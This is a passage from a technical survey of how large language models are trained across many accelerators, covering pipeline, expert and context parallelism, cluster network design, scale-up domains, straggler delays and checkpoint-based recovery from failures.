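*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares several pipeline schedules. If the forward pass and the two halves of the backward pass each take one unit of time, a chip in an ordinary 16-stage pipeline is idle for 45 units per step. Under ZB1P, which postpones computing parameter gradients, it is idle for 15 units and needs no more memory for activations. With 64 microbatches, this reduces the idle fraction from 19% to about 7%. The equal times are a simplification, since the core attention operation has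 no parameters and so no parameter gradients to postpone.

Another schedule, ZB-H2, removes the bubble. With P stages it needs at least 2P−1 microbatches, or 31 for 16 stages. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that it also needs about twice the memory of an interleaved schedule, which they consider negligible in large clusters with abundant memory. The extra memory matters more for mixture-of-experts models, whose training state takes up far more memory relative to their arithmetic.

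### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router gives each token a score for every expert. The token goes to the K experts with the highest scores, and the layer's output is the sum of their results, weighted by the scores. Under expert parallelism, the chips first send each token to the chips that hold its experts (dispatch). Those chips run the experts and return the results to the chips the tokens came from (combine). Dispatch and combine are each an all-to-all, a collective operation in which every chip sends different data to every other chip.

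*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to Nvidia's training software, puts the traffic at

numbers sent per chip and exchange ≈ tokens on the chip × K × d × (N−1)/N.

The backward pass repeats both exchanges. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula assumes a single expert per token and no return trip. For a model that uses six experts per token, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the traffic is about 12 times what the formula gives.

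Expanding an expert group from 8 to 64 chips raises the traffic per chip by only about 13%, which makes large expert groups practical where large tensor groups are not. But with eight chips per server, seven eighths of the possible destinations are then in other servers. The Megatron Core guide estimates that unoptimised exchanges can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several servers. In the smaller models of *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, expert parallelism helped within one server but hurt when it extended across servers.

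Splitting each expert's matrices by tensor parallelism instead is usually worse, because experts are already small. *Heddle* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the all-reduces took 34% of a mixture-of-experts layer's time on 16 GPUs and 57% on 256.

#### Hiding the exchanges

DeepSeek's engineers process the experts in waves. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and send out the results of the previous one. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for hiding the communication completely behind the computation. Running one token through one expert of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 6 × d × w FLOP, where d is the model's overall width and w is the expert's inner width, and moving the token there and back takes 3 × d bytes. The ratio is 2w, or 6,144 FLOP per byte, so a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second can keep up with about 300 trillion FLOP/s of expert computation.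 Because d cancels out, the ratio depends only on the experts' inner width, and a model with many narrow experts needs faster links than one with a few wide ones.

#### Load imbalance

Routers don't spread tokens evenly. If one chip's experts receive 50% more tokens than average, that chip takes about 50% longer, and the others have to wait for it before combining the results. It may also suddenly need more memory.

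The traditional way to balance the load across experts is to add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 relied mainly on a bias that the router adds to each expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their results. After every step, the training software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of the others. DeepSeek reports that the load stayed balanced enough to process every token, whereas some systems cap each expert's load and drop the excess tokens.

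A balancing penalty can also fail without obvious signs. Tao and colleagues describe "token gerrymandering", in which the router learns to reduce the penalty while the actual imbalance grows. Their evidence is a mathematical example and a single training run, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

#### Why inactive parameters cost time

The chips have to store, synchronise and update all the experts, whichever ones a token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, counting an add-on module that predicts extra tokens, and uses 37 billion of them per token. It has about 18 times as much training state as a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token.

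The arithmetic also becomes less efficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, so an expert receives one token in 64 on average. An H100 needs about 300 tokens to stay busy on one matrix, so about 19,000 tokens must enter the layer to give each expert that many. Expert parallelism helps by collecting each expert's tokens from many chips. Even so, in Nvidia's measurements in the Megatron Core guide, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of execution time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Sorting and routing tokens alone adds about 9% to a layer's execution time.

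### Context parallelism

Context parallelism gives each chip a different part of the same text. Most of the network processes each token independently and needs no change. Attention is the exception because each token uses two sets of numbers from earlier tokens, called keys and values, which may be on other chips.

There are several ways to bring them together:

- In ring attention, blocks of keys and values travel around a ring while the chips compute on the blocks they already have.
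- Meta's method gathers all the keys and values on every chip before attention starts. The chips have to wait, but the method copes more easily with batches that pack several documents into one text.
- In the Ulysses method, the chips trade data so that each one temporarily has the whole text but only some of the attention heads. *Untied Ulysses* (2026) limits this to eight GPUs and uses ring attention beyond them.

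Later tokens take more work to process because they have more earlier tokens to attend to, so giving each chip one continuous stretch of equal length would divide the work unevenly. To balance the work across 16 chips, Meta cut each text into 32 pieces and paired them from the outside in, so that the first chip received pieces 1 and 32 and the last received pieces 16 and 17.

Context parallelism works better with longer texts. Making a text 16 times as long means exchanging 16 times as many keys and values, but attention takes 256 times the arithmetic. With short texts, chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for the exchange. The method saves memory only for activations. Chips that share a text each need the same parameters, and they have to sum their gradients as data-parallel replicas do.

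Newer forms of attention make it harder to split a sequence across chips. DeepSeek-V4 compresses the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, and those tokens can be on different chips. Each chip therefore sends its last few uncompressed entries to the next chip. The chips then compress their own parts and gather the compressed entries, so they exchange less data.

### Combining the methods

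Dividing a model in several ways at once generates less traffic than pushing one method to its limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that, to minimise total traffic for a dense model, the numbers of replicas and pipeline stages should each grow with the fourth root of the number of chips, and the tensor split with the square root. With 16 times as many chips, a developer would double the replicas and pipeline stages and quadruple the tensor split. They warn that the calculation ignores idle time, delays and memory speed, and in practice the tensor split is usually no larger than the scale-up domain.

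Fan and colleagues derived a similar rule for combining tensor parallelism with sharded parameters. The best tensor split is

t = √(1.2 × f/s × speed of the fast links ÷ speed of the slow links),

where s is the number of tokens per chip. On 16,384 chips, Llama 3 405B had about 1,000 tokens per chip, an f of 53,248 and a ninefold difference in link speed, which gives t ≈ 24. Meta's servers held only eight chips, so it makes sense that Meta used all eight. With 65,000 tokens per chip, the best split would be about three. The rule leaves out pipelines and any overlap between communication and computation, so it is useful mainly for showing the direction of the trade-off.

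The table compares several published layouts. A 1 means that the run did not use the method.

| Run | Chips | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, texts of 8,192 tokens | 16,384 H100 | 8 | 1 | 16 | Dense |
| Llama 3 405B, texts of 131,072 tokens | 16,384 H100 | 8 | 16 | 16 | Dense |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| A.X K1 | 1,024, later 1,536 H200 | 1 | 1 at first | 16 | 8 |
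| A.X K2 | 512 B200 | 1 | 1, later 2 and 8 | 8 | 8 |

#### Llama 3 405B

In the long-context stage, Meta combined 8-way tensor, 16-way context, 16-way pipeline and 8-way data parallelism, which used 16,384 chips in total (8 × 16 × 16 × 8). The tensor and pipeline splits divided the model into 128 parts of about 3.2 billion parameters each. At 16 bytes per parameter, one part would take up 51 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, so Meta also sharded the gradients and the optimiser's data among chips holding the same part.

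Context parallelism let Meta move from short to long texts while keeping the batch at 16 million tokens. The batch now consisted of 128 long texts instead of about 2,000 short ones, too few to give 128 replicas 16 texts each. Meta therefore cut the number of replicas to eight and split each text across 16 times as many chips, so each replica still had 16 texts for its pipeline.

#### DeepSeek-V3

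DeepSeek's 16 pipeline stages had 128 chips each. Each stage's experts were spread over 64 chips, so the stage had room for two sets of experts. In the attention layers, each of the 128 chips processed different text. The developers avoided tensor parallelism by saving memory elsewhere, for example by recomputing some activations. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, connect the decision to avoid tensor parallelism with the reduced link speed of DeepSeek's chips.

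Spreading the experts over eight servers made communication take about as long as computation. To overlap the two, DeepSeek used DualPipe, a schedule that pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other communicates. DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends, which requires two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work showed this two-way feeding to be unnecessary. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an adjusted version of DualPipe for a model with more than twice as many parameters as the earlier one.

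#### More recent layouts

A.X K1 and A.X K2 are mixture-of-experts models from the Korean company SK Telecom. In tests on 64 servers, switching to 8-way expert and 16-way pipeline parallelism raised A.X K1's speed by 174%, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Network constraints specific to that cluster had slowed the original layout, so the gain is not typical, but it shows how much a poor layout can reduce speed. A.X K2 used half as many pipeline stages, eight, which the larger memory of the B200 made possible, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Its batch works out to 64 microbatches per pipeline. With eight stages and twofold interleaving, the pipeline is idle about 5% of the time.

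Moonshot's Kimi K2, with 1.1 trillion parameters, follows the same pattern. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimisers, describes a setup with groups of 256 GPUs and a batch of 67 million tokens. Each group has 16 pipeline stages, with 16-way expert parallelism within each stage.

Attention layers and expert layers often need different splits, which current software allows. An example in the Megatron Core guide divides 256 GPUs into four pipeline stages of 64. Within each stage, the attention layers use 4-way tensor, 2-way context and 8-way data parallelism. Older software would have limited expert parallelism to the eight data-parallel groups. The newer method, Parallel Folding, spreads the experts over all 64 GPUs in the stage without changing the attention split.

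### What utilisation these systems reach

Training Llama 3 405B achieved 43% of the H100's 16-bit peak on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% with long texts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* reports 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3. With training compute estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, those hours imply about 330 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, and the same speed is only about 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

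Newer chips are much faster in absolute terms. The Megatron Core guide reports 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's GB300, nearly four times the speed of the original run. Tao and colleagues reached 858 trillion per chip on B300s with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model. A GB300's peak is about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so even the higher figure is only about a quarter of that.

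In the largest recent result, Fan and colleagues ran an internal Nvidia model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300s at a combined 1.3×10^19 FLOP/s, or about 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 21% of the chip's 8-bit peak and 42% of its 16-bit peak. Their software shards the parameters as FSDP does, but gathers them one matrix at a time. Unlike the partial sums of tensor parallelism, parameters don't depend on the preceding calculation, so the chips can fetch them early and hide much of the delay. On a test model resembling DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the software was 27–31% faster than a carefully tuned layout with a pipeline.

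In a weak-scaling test, where the total work grows with the cluster so that each chip's share stays the same, speed per chip fell by only 2% between 4,096 and 12,288 chips. A run already at its critical batch size can't grow this way without wasting data.

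## The links between accelerators

Each GPU in Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second. NVLink, the scale-up link, carries 1.5 terabytes per second each way between that GPU and the other 71 in the rack. The scale-out network carries 0.225 terabytes per second each way between the GPU and everything outside the rack. These figures come from Nvidia's specifications, which list double these speeds for the two links because they add both directions together. A 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 of these GPUs in 560 racks, so each GPU can reach nearly all the others only through the slower scale-out network.

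Scale-out networks are built from switches, which have a limited number of ports. In a common layout, the fat tree, each switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports for GPUs and the other half for links to the layer above. If every switch has k ports, two layers can connect k²/2 GPUs at full speed and three layers can connect k³/4. With 64-port switches, that is 2,048 GPUs with two layers and 65,536 with three. The third layer adds delay and raises the cost. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the network costs about $4,400 per connected GPU with two layers and $7,500 with three.

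### Meta's network for 100,000 GPUs

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in a single building. It used more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings for Llama 4. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that connected them, which runs over Ethernet and uses network cards that write directly into the memory of remote machines.

Each building has three layers of switches. A rack switch connects the GPUs in one rack, cluster switches connect the racks in one "AI zone", and aggregator switches connect the zones in the building. The aggregator layers of different buildings link to one another in a full mesh, so Meta can add buildings one at a time.

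Full-speed links everywhere would be expensive, so Meta gave the upper levels of the network less capacity than the GPUs below them could fill, which engineers call oversubscription. The ratio between zones is 1:2.8, compared with 1:7 in the Llama 3 network. At 1:2.8, if every GPU sent data out of its zone at once, each would get 1/2.8 of its normal speed. The ratio between buildings is also 1:2.8.

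Delay also grows with distance. Si and colleagues give it only as multiples of the delay within a rack: 7 times between racks, 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on Meta's network, gives absolute figures for the two longest paths, 20–30 microseconds between zones and at least 50 between buildings. Combined with those multiples, both figures imply a delay of about 2 microseconds within a rack. The table combines data from the two papers and assumes that each GPU has a 50-gigabyte-per-second network card, as in the Llama 3 cluster.

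| Path between two GPUs | Switches on the way | Relative delay | Approximate delay | Speed per GPU when all send at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 | 1 | 2 µs | 50 GB/s |
| Different racks, same zone | 3 | 7 | 12 µs | 50 GB/s |
| Different zones, same building | 5 | 15 | 20–30 µs | 18 GB/s |
| Different buildings | 6 | 30 | 50 µs or more | 18 GB/s |

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of glass fibre. Li and colleagues put the distance between zones at around 5 kilometres, so the fibre alone would add about 25 microseconds of delay. Faster switches could therefore do little to reduce the longer delays.

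A long delay also makes it harder to keep a link busy. At 50 gigabytes per second, a sender needs about 100 kilobytes in transit to fill a path with a 2-microsecond delay, but 2.5 megabytes to fill one with a 50-microsecond delay. If it sends much more than that, data piles up in the switches. Meta handles this with communication software that limits how much data each GPU has outstanding, and with switches that have large buffers. It turned off the network's own congestion control. Li and colleagues report that the switches marked only 0.05% of packets inside buildings as having encountered congestion, and less than 0.01% of those between buildings.

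Meta also replaced parts of NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for collective operations. NCCL copies data through intermediate buffers and uses some of the GPU's processing units to move it. Meta's version, NCCLX, sends data directly from its original location in memory and handles most of the control on the server's CPU. It shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

### Delay plus bandwidth

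The usual estimate for sending one message is

time = fixed delay + size ÷ bandwidth.

Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, call this the Hockney model and give its extension to collective operations:

time = p × fixed delay + q × size ÷ bandwidth.

Here p is the number of sequential rounds, and q is the amount each chip sends, as a multiple of the data's size. For a ring all-reduce among N chips, p is 2(N−1) and q is 2(N−1)/N. The model assumes that all the chips are ready at the same moment, but in practice they are not.

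For small messages, the fixed delay can matter as much as the bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues calculated how long a chip serving DeepSeek-V3 needs to send 32 tokens to their experts and get the results back, about 6 megabytes in all. The exchange takes 121 microseconds over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link and 6.7 microseconds over a 900-gigabyte-per-second one. These figures leave out the fixed delay, which they measured separately for tiny messages at 3.3 microseconds over NVLink and 2.8–3.7 over InfiniBand, a scale-out network common in AI clusters. NVLink's advantage therefore comes from its bandwidth rather than a shorter delay. Adding one delay in each direction brings the totals to about 128 and 13 microseconds, so a link with 18 times the bandwidth makes the exchange less than 10 times as fast.

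Training sends much larger messages, so bandwidth matters more. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, with 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 replicas, and each step took about six seconds. The next table applies the communication model to each kind of traffic in one step, using NVLink's 450 gigabytes per second each way inside an H100 server and the figures for Meta's newer network outside it. It assumes 2-byte numbers, eightfold interleaving of the pipeline and no overlap with computation.

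| Traffic | Consecutive messages | Data sent per chip | Inside a server | Between racks in a zone | Between buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 7,056 | 237 GB | 0.55 s | 4.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Pipeline | 256 | 8.6 GB | 0.02 s | 0.18 s | 0.49 s |
| Data | 254 | 12.6 GB | 0.03 s | 0.25 s | 0.72 s |

Moving the tensor-parallel traffic from NVLink to the network between racks would add more than four seconds to a six-second step. Moving it to the network between buildings would add 13 seconds. The traffic would then take 13.6 seconds in total, of which only about 0.35 seconds is fixed delay and the rest is time spent transferring data. Data-parallel traffic takes 0.72 seconds even between buildings, and most of it can overlap with the backward pass.

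The pipeline sends less data than the replicas do, but its messages are harder to overlap with computation, because a stage can't start on a microbatch before the activations arrive. Meta therefore keeps tensor, context and expert parallelism within a zone, runs pipelines across zones, and lets only data-parallel traffic cross between buildings. Li and colleagues report that just 11.3% of all traffic crosses between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system on this network that applies the same principle by keeping each replica within one zone or building, so that only gradient exchange crosses between buildings.

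This order suits dense models better than mixture-of-experts models with many experts. Each additional expert adds gradients to exchange but doesn't change the activations that pass between pipeline stages. Li and colleagues found that with enough experts, training is faster when the pipeline runs between buildings and the data-parallel traffic stays inside them.

### Larger scale-up domains

If the heaviest traffic has to stay on the fastest links, a larger scale-up domain gives developers more ways to divide a model. Nvidia's manual for its H100-era switches describes a second layer of NVLink switches that could connect up to 256 GPUs, but Meta and DeepSeek trained on clusters of eight-GPU servers. The 72-GPU rack came with the next generation, Blackwell.

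The table compares an H100 server, with the network cards Meta used, to Nvidia's two latest racks, the GB300 and its successor, Vera Rubin. StorageReview lists the GB300 rack's memory and link speeds. All link speeds are per GPU and in one direction.

| | H100 server | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the scale-up domain | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Dense 8-bit peak (10^15 FLOP/s) | 2 | 5 | 17.5 |
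| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |
| Scale-out network | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 225 GB/s |
| Peak FLOP per byte sent over NVLink | 4,400 | 5,600 | 11,700 |

Between the H100 and Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic became almost nine times as fast, while NVLink became 3.3 times as fast and the scale-out network 4.5 times. A Rubin GPU has to do more than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 for every byte it sends, or its links will limit its speed. With 16-bit numbers the imbalance nearly disappears, because Rubin's peak 16-bit speed is only four times the H100's. Developers who use shorter number formats to speed up arithmetic therefore need to shrink their messages too.

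Nvidia quietly lowered bandwidth specifications for its Vera Rubin hardware in the autumn, Amir reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). NVLink fell from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions, and memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The peak arithmetic speed stayed the same, and the scale-out network became an eighth faster. As a result, NVLink is now less than seven times as fast as the scale-out network, compared with nine times in the two earlier systems.

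#### Plans for 1,152 GPUs

Copper cables can carry signals at NVLink speeds for only a few metres, which in practice confines a copper-wired domain to a rack. Larger domains need optical links. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia announced two systems in March 2026 that span several racks and use optics in the scale-up network. One joins 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, and the other joins 1,152 GPUs from the next generation, Feynman.

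The timetable has already slipped. Nvidia planned an intermediate step for 2027, a new rack called Kyber with 144 Rubin Ultra packages, according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2026, ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) cited SemiAnalysis for a delay of about a year, to 2028. The 1,152-GPU system extends the Kyber design, according to Jon Peddie Research, so its planned 2028 release with Feynman now looks optimistic.

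#### Other makers' designs

Google reached thousands of chips per scale-up domain years earlier by doing without a central switch. In its large training systems, each TPU links directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, making the grid a torus. TPU v4 pods had 4,096 chips, and pods of the Ironwood TPU, announced in 2025, have up to 9,216. Copper connects the chips within each block of 64. Between blocks, signals travel as light through optical circuit switches, which use small movable mirrors to steer each beam from one fibre to another. Operators can move the mirrors to give a job a grid of the shape it needs, or to replace a block that contains a faulty chip.

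A torus suits ring all-reduce because every row of chips already forms a ring. It is less suited to the all-to-all exchanges of expert parallelism, in which most data has to pass through other chips. If all 4,096 chips of a 16 × 16 × 16 torus exchange data with one another, half of each chip's data has to cross from one half of the machine to the other. Only 512 links join the halves, one for every four chips on each side, so each chip can use at most a twelfth of the combined speed of its six links. In a wrapped block of 4 × 4 × 4 chips the limit is a third, which is a reason to keep expert groups small. Nvidia's switched design has no such limit within the rack, but it connects far fewer chips.

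Huawei's CloudMatrix is closer to Nvidia's approach. Devraj and colleagues note that it connects 384 accelerators with an all-to-all network. The accelerators are spread over 16 racks joined by optical links, and its scale-up domain has more than five times as many of them as Nvidia's current rack. Amazon's Trainium3 UltraServer, released in late 2025, joins up to 144 chips, and AMD designed its Helios rack for 72 GPUs. The number of chips is a poor basis for ranking these systems, because their chips differ in speed and their links differ in bandwidth and layout.

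### DeepSeek-V3 and the slower links of the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats used for training, but its NVLink runs at 200 gigabytes per second each way instead of 450, and DeepSeek got about 160 in practice. The restriction did not affect the scale-out network between servers. Each server had eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, which gave each GPU the same 50 gigabytes per second as in Meta's Llama 3 cluster. NVLink was only about four times as fast as the scale-out network, compared with nine times for Meta.

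#### What the engineers changed

DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism. With NVLink at 200 gigabytes per second, the tensor-parallel traffic of a dense model like Llama 3 405B would take about 19% as long as its arithmetic, up from 8% on an H100. DeepSeek-V3 instead uses expert parallelism across eight servers, which puts the communication load on the scale-out network between them.

To reduce that traffic, the engineers restricted the model's routing. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, which can be on at most four of the eight servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server it visits, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs within that server. If the router chose experts evenly and at random, a token would need experts on about 5.3 servers on average, so the limit cuts InfiniBand traffic by about a quarter in a typical case and by half when the experts would otherwise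 span all eight servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, NVLink is fast enough for each token to use an average of 3.2 experts per server without slowing the exchange, so the model could have used up to 13 experts per token across four servers.

The engineers also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic in that direction. They returned the results in 16 bits because adding them up required more precision. The DualPipe schedule overlapped most of the remaining communication with computation, but up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units had to handle communication instead of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers for a separate processor to take over this work.

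Dividing the network into eight separate planes, one for each GPU position in a server, saved money. Each plane needs only two layers of switches to connect 2,048 GPUs, so the eight planes together could connect 16,384 at the cost of a two-layer network. In a comparison on 2,048 GPUs, the model trained on 272.8 billion tokens per day with separate planes and 272.5 billion with a conventional single network, a difference within measurement error.

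#### What the results say about links

Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 43.7% of the 16-bit peak, or 38.9% excluding the half of the attention arithmetic that a language model doesn't need. Measured against the 8-bit peak, which applies to most of DeepSeek's arithmetic, utilisation is only 19–22%, compared with Meta's 38–43% over full-speed links. The gap isn't necessarily due to slow links, since some of the model's operations stayed in 16-bit and mixture-of-experts models use hardware less efficiently anyway. Pipeline idle time alone took up about 2 of the 19.9 seconds in each step.

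At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the technical report puts the cost of the training run at $5.576 million. That figure covers only the final run, not earlier research and experiments or what DeepSeek spent on its cluster. At the same rent and 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, Llama 3 405B would have cost about $53 million, or 9.5 times as much. Most of that difference comes from the model's design, because DeepSeek-V3 needs only about a tenth as much arithmetic per token (250 billion FLOP compared with 2,448 billion, by Zhao and colleagues' count).

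DeepSeek's run is good evidence that developers can train a strong model with less than half the usual NVLink bandwidth, if they are free to redesign the model and the software together. It is weaker evidence that the restriction did little harm, because nobody has published the same run on H100s, and DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3 405B. A developer with a dense model, or with a slower network between servers, would also have had fewer ways to compensate for the lower NVLink bandwidth.

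On GB300s, all 64 GPUs of an expert group fit into one 72-GPU rack, so the four-server rule is no longer needed. Nvidia reached 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per chip there with the same model, about three times the 385–432 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured on the H800. The GB300's peak speed is 2.5 times the H800's, so faster links, more memory and two years of better software together account for a further gain of roughly 13–27%. Links as slow as the H800's would probably have reduced the GB300's speed by much more than that, because computation would take 40% as long as on the H800, while the exchanges between experts would take as long as before and could no longer finish during the computation.

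## Waiting, slow chips and failures

GPUs rarely reach a collective operation at the same moment. The early ones have to wait, because a sum over eight GPUs isn't complete until the last one has contributed. If seven GPUs finish a calculation in 10 milliseconds and the eighth takes 11, the group takes 11. If a different GPU is slow the next time, the group loses another millisecond, even though all eight may have the same average speed. In Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, each GPU took part in about 500 tensor-parallel all-reduces per step and could have to wait at each one.

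### How long GPUs wait for each other

Devraj and colleagues measured this waiting in about 300,000 collective operations while fine-tuning four language models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on A100, H100 and H200 GPUs. They couldn't compare arrival times directly because the GPUs' clocks were not synchronised. But all the GPUs finish a collective operation at almost the same moment, so the GPU that records the shortest duration must have arrived last. The extra time recorded by each of the other GPUs is how long it waited for the last one.

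GPUs doing identical work reached the same operation hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an eight-GPU domain, waiting took up nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time. This figure is probably not an average over all GPUs, because the closest match in the detailed results is the median wait of the first GPU to arrive, with the largest model on the newest chips.

To find the cause, the researchers traced the chain of calculations that led up to each operation and compared the first GPU to arrive with the last. Differences in how long matrix multiplications took accounted for 78% of the gap, and differences in attention time for another 15%. The slowest GPU changed from one operation to the next, so replacing a single defective chip would not have helped. Clock speeds, which each GPU adjusts on its own, explain part of the variation. Fixing the clocks of four A100s at the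 same speed reduced the waiting without eliminating it, and slowed training by up to 14%.

### Why waiting grows with the domain

A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually slow GPU at any given moment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how quickly this effect grows. Devraj and colleagues fitted one of its standard distributions, the Gumbel, to the slowest times in groups of four GPUs. If b is the standard deviation of a GPU's computing time between two collective operations, the average wait in a domain of n GPUs is

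wait = b × (μ + σ × (0.577 + ln(n/4))),

where μ and σ are constants from the fit. Every doubling of the domain adds the same amount of waiting. This is a cautious choice, because a distribution with more extreme values fitted the measurements better and would make the wait grow faster. When the researchers fitted the model to a job on 4 GPUs, it predicted the variation in computing times on 128 GPUs well.

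Faster links shorten transfers but not waiting. In a simulation of a 72-GPU domain, keeping communication to at most 12% of each training step required 3.3 times the bandwidth per GPU estimated in simulations that ignore waiting. The ratio implies that waiting takes up about 70% of the time allowed for communication, leaving 30% to transfer the same data. Expanding the domain from 72 to 144 GPUs added enough communication time to cancel the reduction from doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 terabytes per second.

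The best design for a fixed total switch capacity therefore shifts toward fewer GPUs with faster links. At the largest capacity in the simulation, the best domain had 56 GPUs instead of 96. This is only a partial argument against very large domains such as the 1,152-GPU system Nvidia has planned. The simulated model was dense, so the calculation leaves out the benefit of the larger expert groups that a bigger domain can hold.

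The factor of 3.3 is a projection from small experiments. Devraj and colleagues timed fine-tuning on four or eight GPUs, and their 128-GPU job tested the variation in computing times, not the waiting itself. The result also depends heavily on the 12% target. In a related calculation, ignoring waiting underestimated total switch capacity by a factor of 1.6 with a 20% target, 5.6 with 12% and 10 with 11%. The evidence that waiting exists and doesn't shrink with faster links is much stronger than the evidence for its size in a 72-GPU rack.

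### Chips that stay slow

Some chips stay slow for longer than a few milliseconds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that throughput during Llama 3 405B's training varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds.

Power limits can have the same effect. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of Nvidia GB200s in which software lowers the GPUs' power limits when a circuit approaches its capacity. Lowering the limit on even one GPU can slow the whole job, and the other GPUs then draw less power too because they spend more time waiting. If a job must use less power, it is better to lower the limit slightly on every GPU than sharply on a few.

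A persistently slow GPU is easy to miss because it makes all the others look slow too. Meta's diagnostic software looks for the GPU that spends the least time in collective operations, since that is the one the others are waiting for. For jobs that have stopped, the software works out which GPUs are waiting for which and follows the chain to its end. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 such stoppages in jobs with hundreds of GPUs. The software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

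### Restarting from a checkpoint

When a chip fails completely, the others wait for a contribution that never comes. Operators therefore usually save a checkpoint at intervals, which is a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's data. After a failure, they replace the faulty server if necessary, restart the training software on every GPU, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the steps completed since it was saved.

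Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, timed recovery from a failure on 64 A100s with two common improvements, checkpoints kept in memory and spare servers with the software already running. Recovery still took 88 seconds, with 35 spent starting up and loading the checkpoint and 53 spent repeating lost work.

Saving checkpoints too often wastes time on writing them, and saving them too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), an 11-month study of two Meta clusters, uses a classic approximation for the best compromise:

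best interval = √(2 × time to write a checkpoint × average time between failures).

Llama 3 405B's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If a restart takes five minutes and writing a checkpoint stops training for another five, the best interval between checkpoints at this failure rate is 43 minutes. The study's formula then gives an effective training time, the share of total time that goes into lasting progress, of 77%. If writing a checkpoint takes only ten seconds, the best interval falls to 8 minutes and effective training time rises to 93%.

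Larger jobs fail more often because a failure in any one part can stop the whole job. In the Meta study, the average time between failures fell in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs. On the less reliable of the two clusters, a job would therefore fail on average every 1.8 hours with 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes with 131,072.

### What fails at 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs.

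| Cause | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 22.9% |
| Devices on PCIe, the server's internal connection | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in collective operations | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 6.2% |
| Operating-system faults | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 5.6% |
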